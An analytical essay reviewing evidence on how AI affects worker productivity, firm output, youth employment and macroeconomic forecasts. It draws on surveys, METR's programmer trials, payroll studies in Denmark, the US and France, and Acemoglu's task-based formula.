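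Other errors can make the difference too large, since well-run firms may adopt AI sooner and be more productive anyway. Imas's *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* describes a study of more than 12,000 European firms that tried to correct for this by matching the firms to similar American ones. The study estimated that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4% on average. Its data run from 2019 to 2024, so they mostly predate today's tools.

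### What workers do with the time they save

In May and June 2025, Suh and Oh (2026, *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*) asked 5,512 South Korean workers about both time and output. People who had used generative AI for work in the past week had cut their working time by an average of 3.8%, although about half had saved little or nothing. They made up 37.4% of workers, so the saving across the workforce was 1.4%, a little less than in the example above.

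Workers who saved more time did not report producing more. The correlation between time savings and changes in output was 0.008. Suh and Oh conclude that workers mainly used the saved time to rest during working hours.

The correlation is weak evidence for that conclusion. Workers who used all the time they saved to produce more would report higher output but no cut in working time, while those who rested would report the reverse. A mix of the two could produce a zero or negative correlation even if AI had raised average output. Respondents also had to estimate their current output on a scale where their output before using AI was 100, and random errors in those estimates would push the correlation towards zero.

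A more direct measure shows that the share of work time users spent resting rose by 1.3 percentage points. That is well under half of the reported time saving, so rest probably accounts for only part of the saved time.

Futurism reports that more than 80% of the Danish workers in one study said they used the time they saved with AI for more work, and less than 10% said they took time off. Some may have been reluctant to admit to resting. Anders Humlum, who co-wrote the study, also questions whether the extra tasks are productive.

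### Two surveys of executives

Executives see sales and staffing for the whole firm, so they might know whether saved time has turned into output. Yotzov and colleagues asked executives about this in their four-country survey between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69% of the firms used AI, about nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over the past three years. The average reported productivity gain was 0.29% over those three years, and executives expected a further 1.4% over the next three.

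These averages are less precise than they look, because executives chose from five broad answers. The researchers counted a gain of less than 5% as 2.5% and a larger one as 7.5%. Looking ahead, 25% of executives expected a small gain and 12% a large one:

0.25 × 2.5% + 0.12 × 7.5% ≈ 1.5%

Subtracting the losses that a few expected gives roughly the published 1.4%. The 12% who expected large gains account for more than half of that figure. If their gains actually averaged 10%, the overall figure would be about 1.7%.

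Executives whose firms have gained a little may also report "no impact", because sales per employee rise and fall for many reasons and few people could detect an effect of 0.5% over three years. If the firms of the 89% of executives who reported no effect on productivity had gained 0.5% on average, the overall gain would be 0.7% instead of 0.29%.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 American executives at about the same time and found larger gains. They asked how AI had changed output per worker, which gives the "reported" gain. They also asked how it had changed revenue and employment, and subtracted the change in employment from the change in revenue to get an "implied" gain.

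| | Yotzov and colleagues, US firms | Baslandze and colleagues, reported | Baslandze and colleagues, implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Volume of sales per employee | Output per worker | Revenue growth minus employment growth |
| Average past gain | 0.24% over three years | 1.8% in 2025 | 0.6% in 2025 |
| Firms with no gain | At least 91% | At least 50% | At least 75% |
| Average expected gain | 2.25% over three years | 3.0% in 2026 | 1.8% in 2026 |

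Most of the difference between 0.24% and 1.8% seems to come from the question asked. An executive asked about "output per worker" can count faster reports and better decisions that have not brought in any money. On the revenue-based measure, the average in the same survey is 0.6%, which removes about three-quarters of the gap. On that measure, both surveys also show that AI has made no difference to productivity at most firms.

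The remaining gap is harder to explain, particularly since the 0.6% covers one year and the 0.24% covers three. The surveys offered different ranges of answers and used different panels of executives. Weighting the sample of Baslandze and colleagues to resemble the US economy does not narrow the gap, because the average is still 0.6%.

Baslandze and colleagues think reported gains exceed implied ones mainly because revenue takes time to arrive. They point out that the gain executives reported for 2025 about equals the implied gain they expected for 2026. But the 2026 figure is a forecast by the same executives, and the two measures still differ by 1.2 points that year. The same pattern would appear if executives overrated AI. Comparing the forecasts with the firms' actual 2026 revenue would help separate the two explanations.

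Even when firms' revenue gains are real, the total gain across all firms may be smaller. In the May 2026 revision of their paper, Baslandze and colleagues find that productivity gains were most closely linked to developing products and reaching customers. If a firm uses AI to win customers from a rival, its sales per employee rise and the rival's fall. Both surveys cover only the effects of a firm's own AI use, so neither average would include the rival's loss.

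Executives and employees also disagree about the size of the gains. Yotzov and colleagues put the same questions to American employees, who estimated the past gain at 0.49%, twice the American executives' figure. For the next three years, the employees expected a gain of 0.92%, while the executives expected 2.25%. Executives have a good record of forecasting their own firm's sales a year ahead, but judging how much of a change is due to AI is a different skill.

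### How well people judge their own speed

To say how much time AI saved, a worker has to guess how long the task would have taken without it. The research organisation METR compared such guesses with measurements in a randomised trial in early 2025. According to Imas, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, with AI allowed on a random selection. They expected AI to speed them up by 24% and afterwards believed it had sped them up by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it.

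The slowdown is out of date because coding tools have improved a great deal. But the programmers misjudged the tools' effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points, which is still a reason to distrust self-reports. That figure comes from 16 people using early tools, so subtracting 40 points from every survey result would be unjustified.

METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten programmers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero effect.

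METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. More programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of the participants also said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI.

Suppose programmers have ten tasks that would take equally long without AI, and AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 50% on the other three. The average saving is 18.5%. If the programmers keep those three tasks out of the experiment, the measured saving will be only 5%.

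The available data can show only part of this bias, because nobody measured the missing tasks. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalysed the results and found speed-ups of 5% to 25% depending on the tasks and programmers, compared with 6% overall. Agents have made measurement even harder, because a programmer who works on something else while an agent runs cannot easily say how long either task took.

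Even an accurate measure of speed can overstate how much more valuable a person's work has become. METR (2026) illustrates this with a software engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and writing code. AI speeds up only the coding. The engineer can compare the time needed with and without AI using either the old mix of tasks or the new mix, which contains more code.

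| What the engineer compares | Gain if AI makes coding twice as fast | Gain if AI makes coding five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed for the old mix of tasks | 33% | 67% |
| Value of the work | 41% | 124% |
| Time needed for the new mix of tasks | 50% | 200% |

In the middle row, value is assumed to equal the square root of documents × code changes, so each is worth more when there is more of the other. People who estimate how long their current work would have taken before AI will give an answer like the bottom row. Their estimate will include tasks they wouldn't have done before AI made them quicker.

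People report larger gains from AI in speed than in value. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of the increase in value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so keen users may be overrepresented.

The highest estimates look doubtful. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the change. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. In a separate analysis of seven staff members' work with a coding agent, METR (2026) estimated time savings of 1.5 to 13 times on the tasks where they used it. METR treated these figures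 as a rough upper limit on the true gain.

Measurement can also confirm that AI helps. Imas reports that customer-support agents at a large software firm resolved 14–15% more issues an hour after they got an AI assistant. That figure comes from the firm's records, so it doesn't depend on how fast the agents thought they were working.

Experiments that measure sales give mixed results. In seven trials in online retail, customer-service chatbots raised sales by 16% and AI-written product descriptions raised them by about 2%. But among 640 small-business owners in Kenya, access to an AI adviser had no significant average effect on revenue or profit. Owners whose businesses were already doing well improved by about 15%, while struggling owners did 8–10% worse, which shows that a tool can help many firms without raising the average.

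### From written code to released software

Researchers can follow a productivity gain in software through several stages of production, because programmers leave a record at each one. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined public GitHub records with Microsoft's data on AI tool use by more than 100,000 developers. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, and compared what the two did next.

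Tools that complete code as the developer types raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer raised the total effect to 140%, and adding agents that work alone raised it to 180%. The effect was much smaller at later stages.

| Stage of production | Activity after adopting all three kinds of tool (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code written | 17.3 |
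| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A firm would think its programmers had become 17 times as productive if it measured lines of code, but only 30% more productive if it counted releases. The researchers attribute this gap to the fact that people still have to review changes, combine them and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that neither is a good substitute for the other.

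With equal weights on the two, chosen here only for illustration, that elasticity gives

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If human effort stays the same, doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. Further gains would require faster reviewing or agents that take over the reviewing too.

Releases are an imperfect measure of output too. A team that puts five new features into each release instead of two produces more software with the same number of releases, so the 30% could be too low. It could also be too high if developers tend to adopt AI tools just as they start a busy project. Demirer and colleagues tried to rule this out by matching developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and by running the same test on coding tools without AI.

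Developers can release more software without people using more of it. The number of new apps has risen in most of the four marketplaces the researchers examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The marketplaces also leave out software that companies write for themselves, where many firms would expect to benefit.

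### The productivity J-curve

Executives who see little return from AI sometimes say it is too early to judge. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson make this argument more precise with the productivity J-curve. To benefit from a major new technology, a firm has to train staff, reorganise work and clean up its data. This work creates something of lasting value, but the accounts record the wages as a cost without counting what the staff have built as output. Measured productivity therefore falls at first and rises later, when the investment pays off.

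Suppose the firm of 100 people normally produces 100 units of output. It moves four people to reorganisation in the first year and two in the second, which makes ordinary work 3% more productive in the second year and 6% in the third.

| Year | People on ordinary work | Recorded output | Output including reorganisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| Second | 98 | 100.9 | 103 |
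| Third | 100 | 106 | 106 |

In the last column, the reorganisation is valued at what those employees would otherwise have produced. Recorded output falls by 4% in the first year, although the firm has produced just as much in total. Recorded output then grows by about 5% a year, while true growth is about 3%. The J-curve is therefore a reason to distrust both an early slump in productivity and a later boom.

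The best evidence for the J-curve comes from earlier technology. Imas reports the three economists' estimate that the level of total factor productivity would be 15.9% higher than the official figures if unrecorded investment linked to computers and software were counted. Imas also cites work by Kristina McElheran and colleagues suggesting that the same thing is happening with AI. Neither finding shows how much of today's missing gain is due to unrecorded investment.

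To cancel out the 2% saving in the firm of 100, staff would have to spend 80 hours a week on reorganisation, the equivalent of two full-time jobs. That is plausible for a firm in the middle of an overhaul, but not for one that has bought some subscriptions and changed nothing else. The second kind of firm seems more common. Baslandze and colleagues describe adoption as widespread but shallow. Median expected spending in 2026 is $357 per employee at small firms and $258 at large ones, mostly on subscriptions, services and training. Those figures leave out most of the time staff spend learning the tools, so they don't rule out a J-curve.

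A steady amount of reorganisation also cannot hold back growth for long. A firm that assigns two people to this work every year records less output than it otherwise would, but its growth rate is lower only in the first year. The J-curve can explain several years of missing growth only if firms invest more in reorganisation each year.

Without a timetable, the argument is impossible to refute, because weak productivity can always be read as a sign of large gains to come. But researchers could test its prediction that firms investing heavily in reorganisation will fall behind similar firms at first and overtake them later. The European study that Imas describes offers partial support. Each extra percentage point of spending on staff training added 5.9 points to the productivity gain from AI. But firms that train their staff well may also be better managed in other ways, and the result does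 not show whether their productivity fell first.

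## What payroll records show

Payroll records are a good source on jobs and pay, but they contain nothing about AI. They typically give a worker's employer, occupation, earnings and start date, and in some countries hours. If an accounts clerk starts doing half her work with a chatbot while her job title, hours and salary stay the same, her record will not change.

Economists therefore need another source of data on AI use. They can survey workers about their AI use and link the answers to payroll records, though a survey can misclassify individual workers. Or they can give each occupation an exposure score, which predicts how much of its work AI could do. The score isn't based on observed use, and it can be wrong about a whole occupation.

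### Users and non-users in Denmark

Some of the best linked data come from Denmark. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed workers in 11 occupations where AI chatbots can save time, including accountants, software developers and teachers. They invited 115,000 people in late 2023 and again in late 2024, and each time received about 25,000 complete responses from 7,000 workplaces. Statistics Denmark linked the answers to monthly records of each person's earnings, hours and occupation.

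People who use AI may earn more for reasons that have nothing to do with it. The researchers therefore used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares changes instead of levels:

estimated effect = change in users' earnings − change in non-users' earnings

Both changes are measured from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to after it. The method assumes that without chatbots, the two groups' earnings would have changed by the same amount.

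The researchers found no effect on earnings, hours or hourly wages up to June 2024, and their confidence intervals ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Users reported saving an average of 2.8% of their working hours.

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), a revised version of the paper, extends the records to December 2024 and rules out effects larger than 2%. The limit is wider than before because the estimates are less precise, but they still centre on zero. In the revision, users whose employers encouraged AI earned about 9% more than non-users without such encouragement. Comparing earnings levels would have been misleading because that gap already existed before ChatGPT.

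The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day and for those who said they saved more than an hour a day. Workers' own impressions match the records. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, RFBerlin's summary of the research, reports that 98% of users said chatbots had not affected their earnings.

The tools may still have been useful. Humlum and Vestergaard estimated in 2025 that only 3–7% of workers' productivity gains reached their pay. If a time saving of 2.8% raises productivity by about as much, earnings would rise by 0.1–0.2%, which is far too little for either version of the study to detect. Even if the saving doubled, earnings would rise by no more than 0.4%. Recorded hours are no better a measure, because an employee who finishes early and rests is still paid for the same hours.

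The one outcome that changed was occupational switching. By December 2024, users had increased their hours in their latest occupation by about 4% of a full-time job relative to non-users, which means they were more likely to have switched. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes.

Those 12 points should not be credited to AI, because the comparison group includes everyone who stayed in the same occupation, and changing occupation often brings a raise with or without a chatbot. A fairer comparison would be with non-users who also switched. As the researchers acknowledge, it is also unclear whether chatbots helped people enter new occupations or whether newcomers found chatbots more useful.

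The Danish results cover chatbot use in 2023 and 2024, before most firms could use AI agents, so they are weak evidence about the effects of today's tools.

### How misclassified users shrink an estimated effect

Hidden use makes AI's effect look too small in comparisons between workers, just as it does in comparisons between firms. Reported users who don't really use AI shrink the estimate further. In general,

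observed effect = true effect × (share of real users among reported users − share of real users among reported non-users)

For example, if 95% of reported users and 30% of reported non-users really use AI, the observed effect is 65% of the true effect. Reversing the formula gives the largest possible true effect when a study has ruled out an observed effect above 2%.

| Real users among reported users | Real users among reported non-users | Share of the effect that remains | Largest true effect if the observed limit is 2% |
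|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 2.0% |
| 95% | 10% | 85% | 2.4% |
| 95% | 30% | 65% | 3.1% |
| 95% | 60% | 35% | 5.7% |

The formula holds only under three assumptions:

1. AI has the same average effect on the real users in both groups.
2. Apart from AI, the outcome would have changed equally in both groups.
3. One person's AI use does not affect anybody else's outcome.

The first assumption probably fails, because people who deny using AI may use it less. If admitted users gain 2% and hidden users only 1%, the observed effect in the example is 1.6%, or 80% of the effect on admitted users.

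If the second assumption fails, the error can go in either direction. People who admit to using AI may be more ambitious and already on their way to higher pay, which would make the effect look too large. Difference-in-differences removes any fixed gap between the groups, but not a difference in how fast their pay was already rising. The Danish users' earnings were rising slightly faster before ChatGPT, and Humlum and Vestergaard adjusted for this.

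The third assumption matters most for claims about the whole labour market. If AI lowered pay equally for everyone in an occupation, comparing users with non-users would not reveal the drop, even if the survey classified everyone correctly. Humlum and Vestergaard looked for such an effect and found little sign of one. The 11 occupations they studied kept a stable 20% share of all hours and earnings in Denmark, and almost all non-users said AI had not affected their pay.

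Hidden AI use is unlikely to explain the Danish result. The survey invitations came through each person's official digital mailbox rather than from an employer, so respondents had less reason to hide their use. Even if 30% of the reported non-users actually used AI, the upper limit on the true effect would rise only from 2% to about 3%. Misclassification shrinks the measured effect but doesn't remove it unless the two groups contain nearly the same share of real users.

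The problem is more serious when researchers compare workplaces instead of people. At Danish workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots, about 41% of workers used them, compared with 76% at workplaces that encouraged their use but did nothing more. The arithmetic is the same as with misreporting, although nobody has misreported anything here. Use differs by only 35 percentage points between the two kinds of workplace, so a 2% effect on each user would appear as a 0.7% difference between them. If only daily use matters, the rates are 7% and 18%, and the comparison would show just 11% of the effect.

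Humlum and Vestergaard found no unusual changes in employment, hiring or wage bills at workplaces that encouraged AI use. This is good evidence that encouragement had not changed staffing much by the end of 2024. It is weaker evidence about the effect of AI use itself, because so many people used AI without encouragement.

### Young Americans in exposed jobs

The best-known American study uses exposure scores instead of a survey. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms that together employ more than 26 million American workers. They followed full-time staff at firms that appeared in the data every month from January 2021 to June 2026, a sample of 3.5 to 5 million people a month.

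Brynjolfsson and colleagues took their main exposure scores from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. Roughly, a task gets a full point if a language model could at least halve the time it takes, and half a point if the model would need additional software to do so. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used ratings by the AI model GPT-4 and sorted occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed.

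They found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. The picture was different for workers aged 22 to 25. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. If it had been 100 in both at the start, it would have ended at 89 and 110, and

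1 − 89 ÷ 110 ≈ 19%

Young people therefore held 19% fewer jobs in exposed occupations than they would have if those jobs had grown as fast as their jobs elsewhere. This doesn't mean that 19% of young workers in these occupations lost their jobs. Nearly half of the gap comes from growth in less exposed work, and the rest mostly reflects firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

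The shortfall has continued to grow since July 2025, when the researchers first measured it at 15%. They describe the pattern as an early warning sign rather than proof that AI caused it, because exposed occupations differ from others in many ways. The next table shows how the estimate changes when they adjust for some of these differences. It compares only the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, at firms with records since 2018.

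| Adjustment | Growth in jobs for 22- to 25-year-olds, most exposed minus least exposed |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

Education is the most important rival explanation. If the pandemic left recent graduates less prepared for work, for example, then even without AI, employers would have hired fewer of them for jobs that require degrees. Adjusting for education halves the gap. With all three adjustments, the estimate has a margin of error from about −19 to +3 points, so it is compatible with a large effect or none.

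But adjusting for education may also remove part of a real effect. Language models are good at the written knowledge that universities teach, so a job may be vulnerable to AI because it needs a degree. It is hard to separate the effects of education and AI exposure in the data, because graduates make up no more than 35% of the workforce in any occupation in the least exposed fifth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues sensibly treat the estimates with and without the adjustment as the ends of a range.

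The pandemic also complicates the timing. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose in 2020 by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall could be a reversal of the earlier boom, but the other 17 took relative employment below its pre-pandemic level.

Interest rates seem to explain very little, but the researchers measured each occupation's sensitivity to them using rate changes before 2020, which mainly affected industries that produce goods. The rises in 2022 may have affected office work at technology companies differently. The role of remote work is also still disputed. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler used online professional profiles and job postings, and found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent effect of AI on junior hiring.

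The size of the gap may also be specific to ADP's customers, who tend to be larger firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government household survey. The two sources showed similar gaps within professional, information and financial services (23.1 and 21.3 points) and differed most in education, health and public administration. A change in how the Census Bureau weighted the household survey may explain part of the difference between the sources.

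### How well exposure scores predict use

The American estimate depends on exposure scores that identify the jobs AI influences most. The St. Louis Fed study of generative AI and work tasks compared several such scores with what workers reported in the RPS. The scores explained between 5% and 53% of the variation in AI use across occupations (correlations of about 0.2 and 0.7), so the choice of score matters a great deal.

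The errors also follow a pattern. People in clerical and administrative jobs use generative AI less than their jobs' high exposure scores predict, perhaps because of privacy rules or because they have less freedom to choose their tools. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found the same in a separate American survey, and also found that managers used AI more than predicted.

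A researcher who treats exposure as use will overestimate AI use among office clerks and underestimate it among managers. If clerical jobs disappear because firms move them abroad or replace paper forms with ordinary software, the researcher may attribute the loss to AI, which few people in those jobs use.

Worker use is also an imperfect measure of how AI affects jobs. If a company replaces half its call centre staff with a chatbot, a survey of the remaining staff may find no AI use, even though AI has clearly affected their occupation. An exposure score could correctly mark the job as vulnerable. Employers might also hire fewer juniors because they expect AI to do the work soon. Exposure scores can therefore be useful for studying job losses even if they are poor estimates of current use.

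When Brynjolfsson and colleagues used five other sets of exposure scores, employment of young workers in the most exposed group fell by 10–13%, so the pattern doesn't depend on one choice of score. They also used Claude's logs to separate occupations where people mostly ask AI to do tasks for them from those where they mostly work with it. Young people's employment fell only in the first group. This is consistent with an effect of AI, although chats in the logs are often assigned to the wrong occupation.

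The researchers could not compare firms that use AI with firms that don't, because ADP had removed the information identifying each firm. As a partial substitute, they compared states. The fall for young workers in the most exposed jobs was steepest, at about 19%, in states where people use Claude most relative to the size of the workforce. But these states may also have more technology companies, so the comparison does not rule out other causes.

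### Whether the decline occurs at firms that use AI

If AI is reducing junior hiring, the decline should be larger at firms that use it. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall in early-career employment in exposed occupations in Denmark, but the fall was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Some employees at other workplaces used chatbots unofficially, so this comparison would miss part of AI's effect, but about a third of the effect should still have been visible.

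An American study reached a different conclusion. According to ProMarket, Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger used CVs and job advertisements covering about 62 million workers at 285,000 firms, and found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted generative AI while senior employment hardly changed. They identified adopters by looking for AI skills in job advertisements. Firms that hire people to build AI into their operations probably use it far more intensively than firms that encourage staff to use a chatbot, which may explain why the two studies disagree. The firms hiring for AI skills may also have been growing or restructuring for other reasons.

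French evidence lies between the two. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Contract terminations also fell, and total employment at firms that reported intensive AI use did not differ significantly from employment elsewhere. A firm that hires ten fewer people and loses ten fewer ends the year with the same headcount, so the change would not appear in statistics on total employment.

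Canadian evidence gives more reason to look for other causes of the decline in youth hiring. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) reports that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI was substantially reducing hiring. Youth hiring also fell in occupations with little exposure to AI.

Studies that cover workers of all ages tend to find smaller effects. Hartley and colleagues found no statistically significant change in American job advertisements or layoffs in occupations more exposed to AI. Their estimate for job advertisements was negative, so a small effect remains possible. An average over all ages could also easily hide a decline confined to people in their early twenties.

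### What firms say about their own headcount

The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses directly how AI affected their total employment over the past six months. Tabarrok gives the answers.

| Effect of AI on total employment | December 2023 to February 2024 | November 2025 to February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Increased it | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Decreased it | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| No change | 94.6% | 95.7% |

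These percentages almost certainly refer to firms that use AI rather than to all firms, because 5.4% reported a change in the first round, when only about 5% of all American firms used AI. If the 2025–26 percentages also refer to AI users, who were about 18% of firms, fewer than 1% of all firms reported that AI had changed their headcount in either direction.

The answers seem to contradict the American payroll study, but both can be right. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups in November 2022. A shortfall of 19% in those jobs is therefore equivalent to at most about

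0.10 × 0.57 × 0.19 ≈ 1.1%

of all employees. A firm with 100 staff would be missing roughly one young employee after three and a half years, or about 0.15% of its workforce in each six-month period. Hardly any manager would notice this, let alone attribute it to AI. The firm may also have hired somebody older instead, in which case "no change" is the correct answer.

Firms' answers can also misstate AI's effect on jobs. A respondent who doesn't know that colleagues use AI can't report its effect on hiring, and one whose firm cut jobs for financial reasons may prefer to blame AI. The small net effect of 0.3 percentage points (2.3% minus 2.0%) also doesn't show how many jobs were involved, because the figures are firm-weighted.

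Tabarrok reports that 10% of AI-using firms said AI had performed a task that an employee used to do, while about 2% reported lower employment. Most firms that hand tasks to AI therefore seem to give the employee other work, at least at first. Executives' reports of no effect in other surveys are consistent with this.

### What payroll data can say about the speed of diffusion

Payroll data cannot measure how fast AI is spreading, because changes in employment depend on more than use. In simplified form,

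employment gap = difference in AI use × effect of use on employment + effect of other causes

Suppose that in July 2025 AI use was 30 percentage points higher in exposed occupations than in others, and that using AI reduced young people's employment by 50%. This would produce that month's 15% shortfall. The table shows three hypothetical explanations for the shortfall's rise to 19% by June 2026.

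| Explanation for the wider gap | Difference in AI use | Effect of use | Other causes | Employment gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, July 2025 | 30 points | 50% | 0 | 15% |
| AI use spreads | 38 points | 50% | 0 | 19% |
| AI replaces more work where people already use it | 30 points | 63% | 0 | 19% |
| Graduate hiring weakens for other reasons | 30 points | 50% | 4 points | 19% |

Payroll records would look identical in the last three rows. Exposure scores can't distinguish those rows either, because an occupation's score is the same whether none of its workers use AI or all of them do.

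A lack of change in payroll data is just as hard to interpret. Chatbots had no effect on earnings or hours in Denmark, even though between 41% and 93% of workers had used them, depending on how actively employers encouraged their use. Anyone judging adoption from payroll data alone would have concluded that almost nobody used AI. Adoption could also be nearly complete before employment changes, if firms first use the time they save for other tasks.

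Payroll records are much better at testing claims about consequences. In the United States they rule out large job losses across all exposed occupations by mid-2026, at least among ADP's customers. In Denmark they rule out large average effects on users' pay by the end of 2024. They can also reveal changes in hiring that firms don't report, as the French and American studies show.

Repeating the Danish survey every year and linking it to the same records would help separate the spread of AI from its effects. The survey would show how much use had grown, and the records would show whether new users' jobs and pay changed afterwards. American researchers could do something similar by linking firms' BTOS answers to administrative employment records, though they would also need to ask employees whether they use AI, since firms that answer "no" often have employees who do.

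## What measurement error does to economic forecasts

Any forecast of AI's effect on the economy requires an assumption about how much work people will use AI for. An error in the measured adoption rate can make the forecast too high, too low or wrong about timing, depending on how the forecaster uses the rate.

### Where adoption enters the formula

Many forecasters start from a formula that the economist Daron Acemoglu proposed in 2024 in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. It estimates AI's effect on total factor productivity (TFP), or output per unit of labour and capital combined:

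TFP gain = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving

share affected = share exposed to AI × share of exposed tasks for which firms adopt it

The first line follows from Hulten's theorem. If invoicing accounts for 2% of all costs in the economy and becomes 10% cheaper, the economy can produce about 0.2% more with the same resources.

Acemoglu estimated that about 20% of tasks were exposed to AI and that firms could profitably automate 23% of those within ten years. For the cost saving, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) explains, he used a labour saving of 27% from early studies of call-centre work and writing. Labour makes up about 57% of the cost of the exposed tasks, so the total saving is roughly 15%. The gain over ten years is then

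0.20 × 0.23 × 0.15 ≈ 0.7%

The published version of the paper puts the gain at no more than 0.66%. An earlier draft put it at about 0.55% after allowing for tasks that are harder for AI to learn, according to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025). All these figures predate the wide use of AI agents. A later revision of *The Tragedy of Productivity* reports that in October 2026 Acemoglu said agents had arrived faster than he expected, but that adoption in production was still slow.

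If firms adopt AI for 46% of exposed tasks instead of 23%, the formula gives a gain of 1.4%, twice as much. The true gain would probably less than double, because firms have reason to start with the tasks where AI saves most. Nobody knows how quickly the savings shrink. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) points out that most studies of firms rely on yes-or-no measures of adoption, which can't show whether returns fall as firms use AI for more tasks.

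The 23% came from a study of which tasks would be worth automating with computer vision, so no adoption survey can correct it. Replacing it with the share of workers who use generative AI in the RPS, 41%, would raise the forecast to 1.2%. This would be a mistake because the RPS counts someone who uses AI for one of ten exposed tasks as a whole user, when the formula should count them as a tenth.

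The formula also limits how much an error in the adoption rate can change the forecast. Even if firms adopted AI for every exposed task, Acemoglu's other inputs would give a gain of only 3% (20% of 15%). A much higher forecast would require more exposed tasks or larger savings.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* gets a gain of about 20% over a decade by replacing the 27% with a productivity boost of 175%. Multiplying 20% by 57% by 175% gives that result, so the calculation seems to leave out the adoption share. Including the 23% share would cut the gain to 4.6%. The calculation also treats the 175% boost as a cost saving, but somebody who works 2.75 times as fast needs 36% of the time, a saving of 64%. With both changes the formula gives about 1.7%, although it's less accurate for savings this large.

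### Current forecasts and their adoption data

Newer forecasts mostly give larger gains than Acemoglu's, and they get their adoption rates from different places. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, presents the forecast of the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. He keeps the 23% but treats it as the share that firms will adopt eventually, and adds a term for how far they have got:

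TFP gain by a given year = long-run gain × adoption rate in that year

Adoption here means the share of profitable AI tasks for which people already use AI. No direct measure of that share exists, so Arnon bases its path on the RPS and on how earlier technologies spread. In the RPS, 26.4% of workers used generative AI in the second half of 2024. The earlier technologies were used by between 40% and 50% of workers by the end of their first decade.

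The comparison with earlier technologies uses rates that measure different things. For personal computers and the internet, the rate is the share of workers who used them. For cloud computing, it is the share of employees whose firm used it, which is usually higher than the share who used it themselves. For smartphones, it is the share of job advertisements in industries where at least 2% of advertisements mention them. The RPS rate for generative AI passed 40% three years after ChatGPT's release. That could mean AI is spreading much faster than computers did, or that occasionally asking a chatbot a question takes less commitment than giving every worker a computer.

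Arnon estimates that 40% of the economy is exposed to AI, twice Acemoglu's figure, mainly because he includes tasks for which AI could do 50% to 90% of the work. The higher exposure estimate alone doubles the forecast, just as doubling the adoption share would.

The OECD relies on surveys of firms. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) adapts Acemoglu's method to individual sectors, considers slow, medium and fast adoption, and adjusts national adoption rates to make them comparable. It forecasts that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the most exposed countries. *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2025) describes adoption as still limited, citing official surveys that ask about core business functions and regular use. At the time, the BTOS asked only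 about AI used in producing goods or services.

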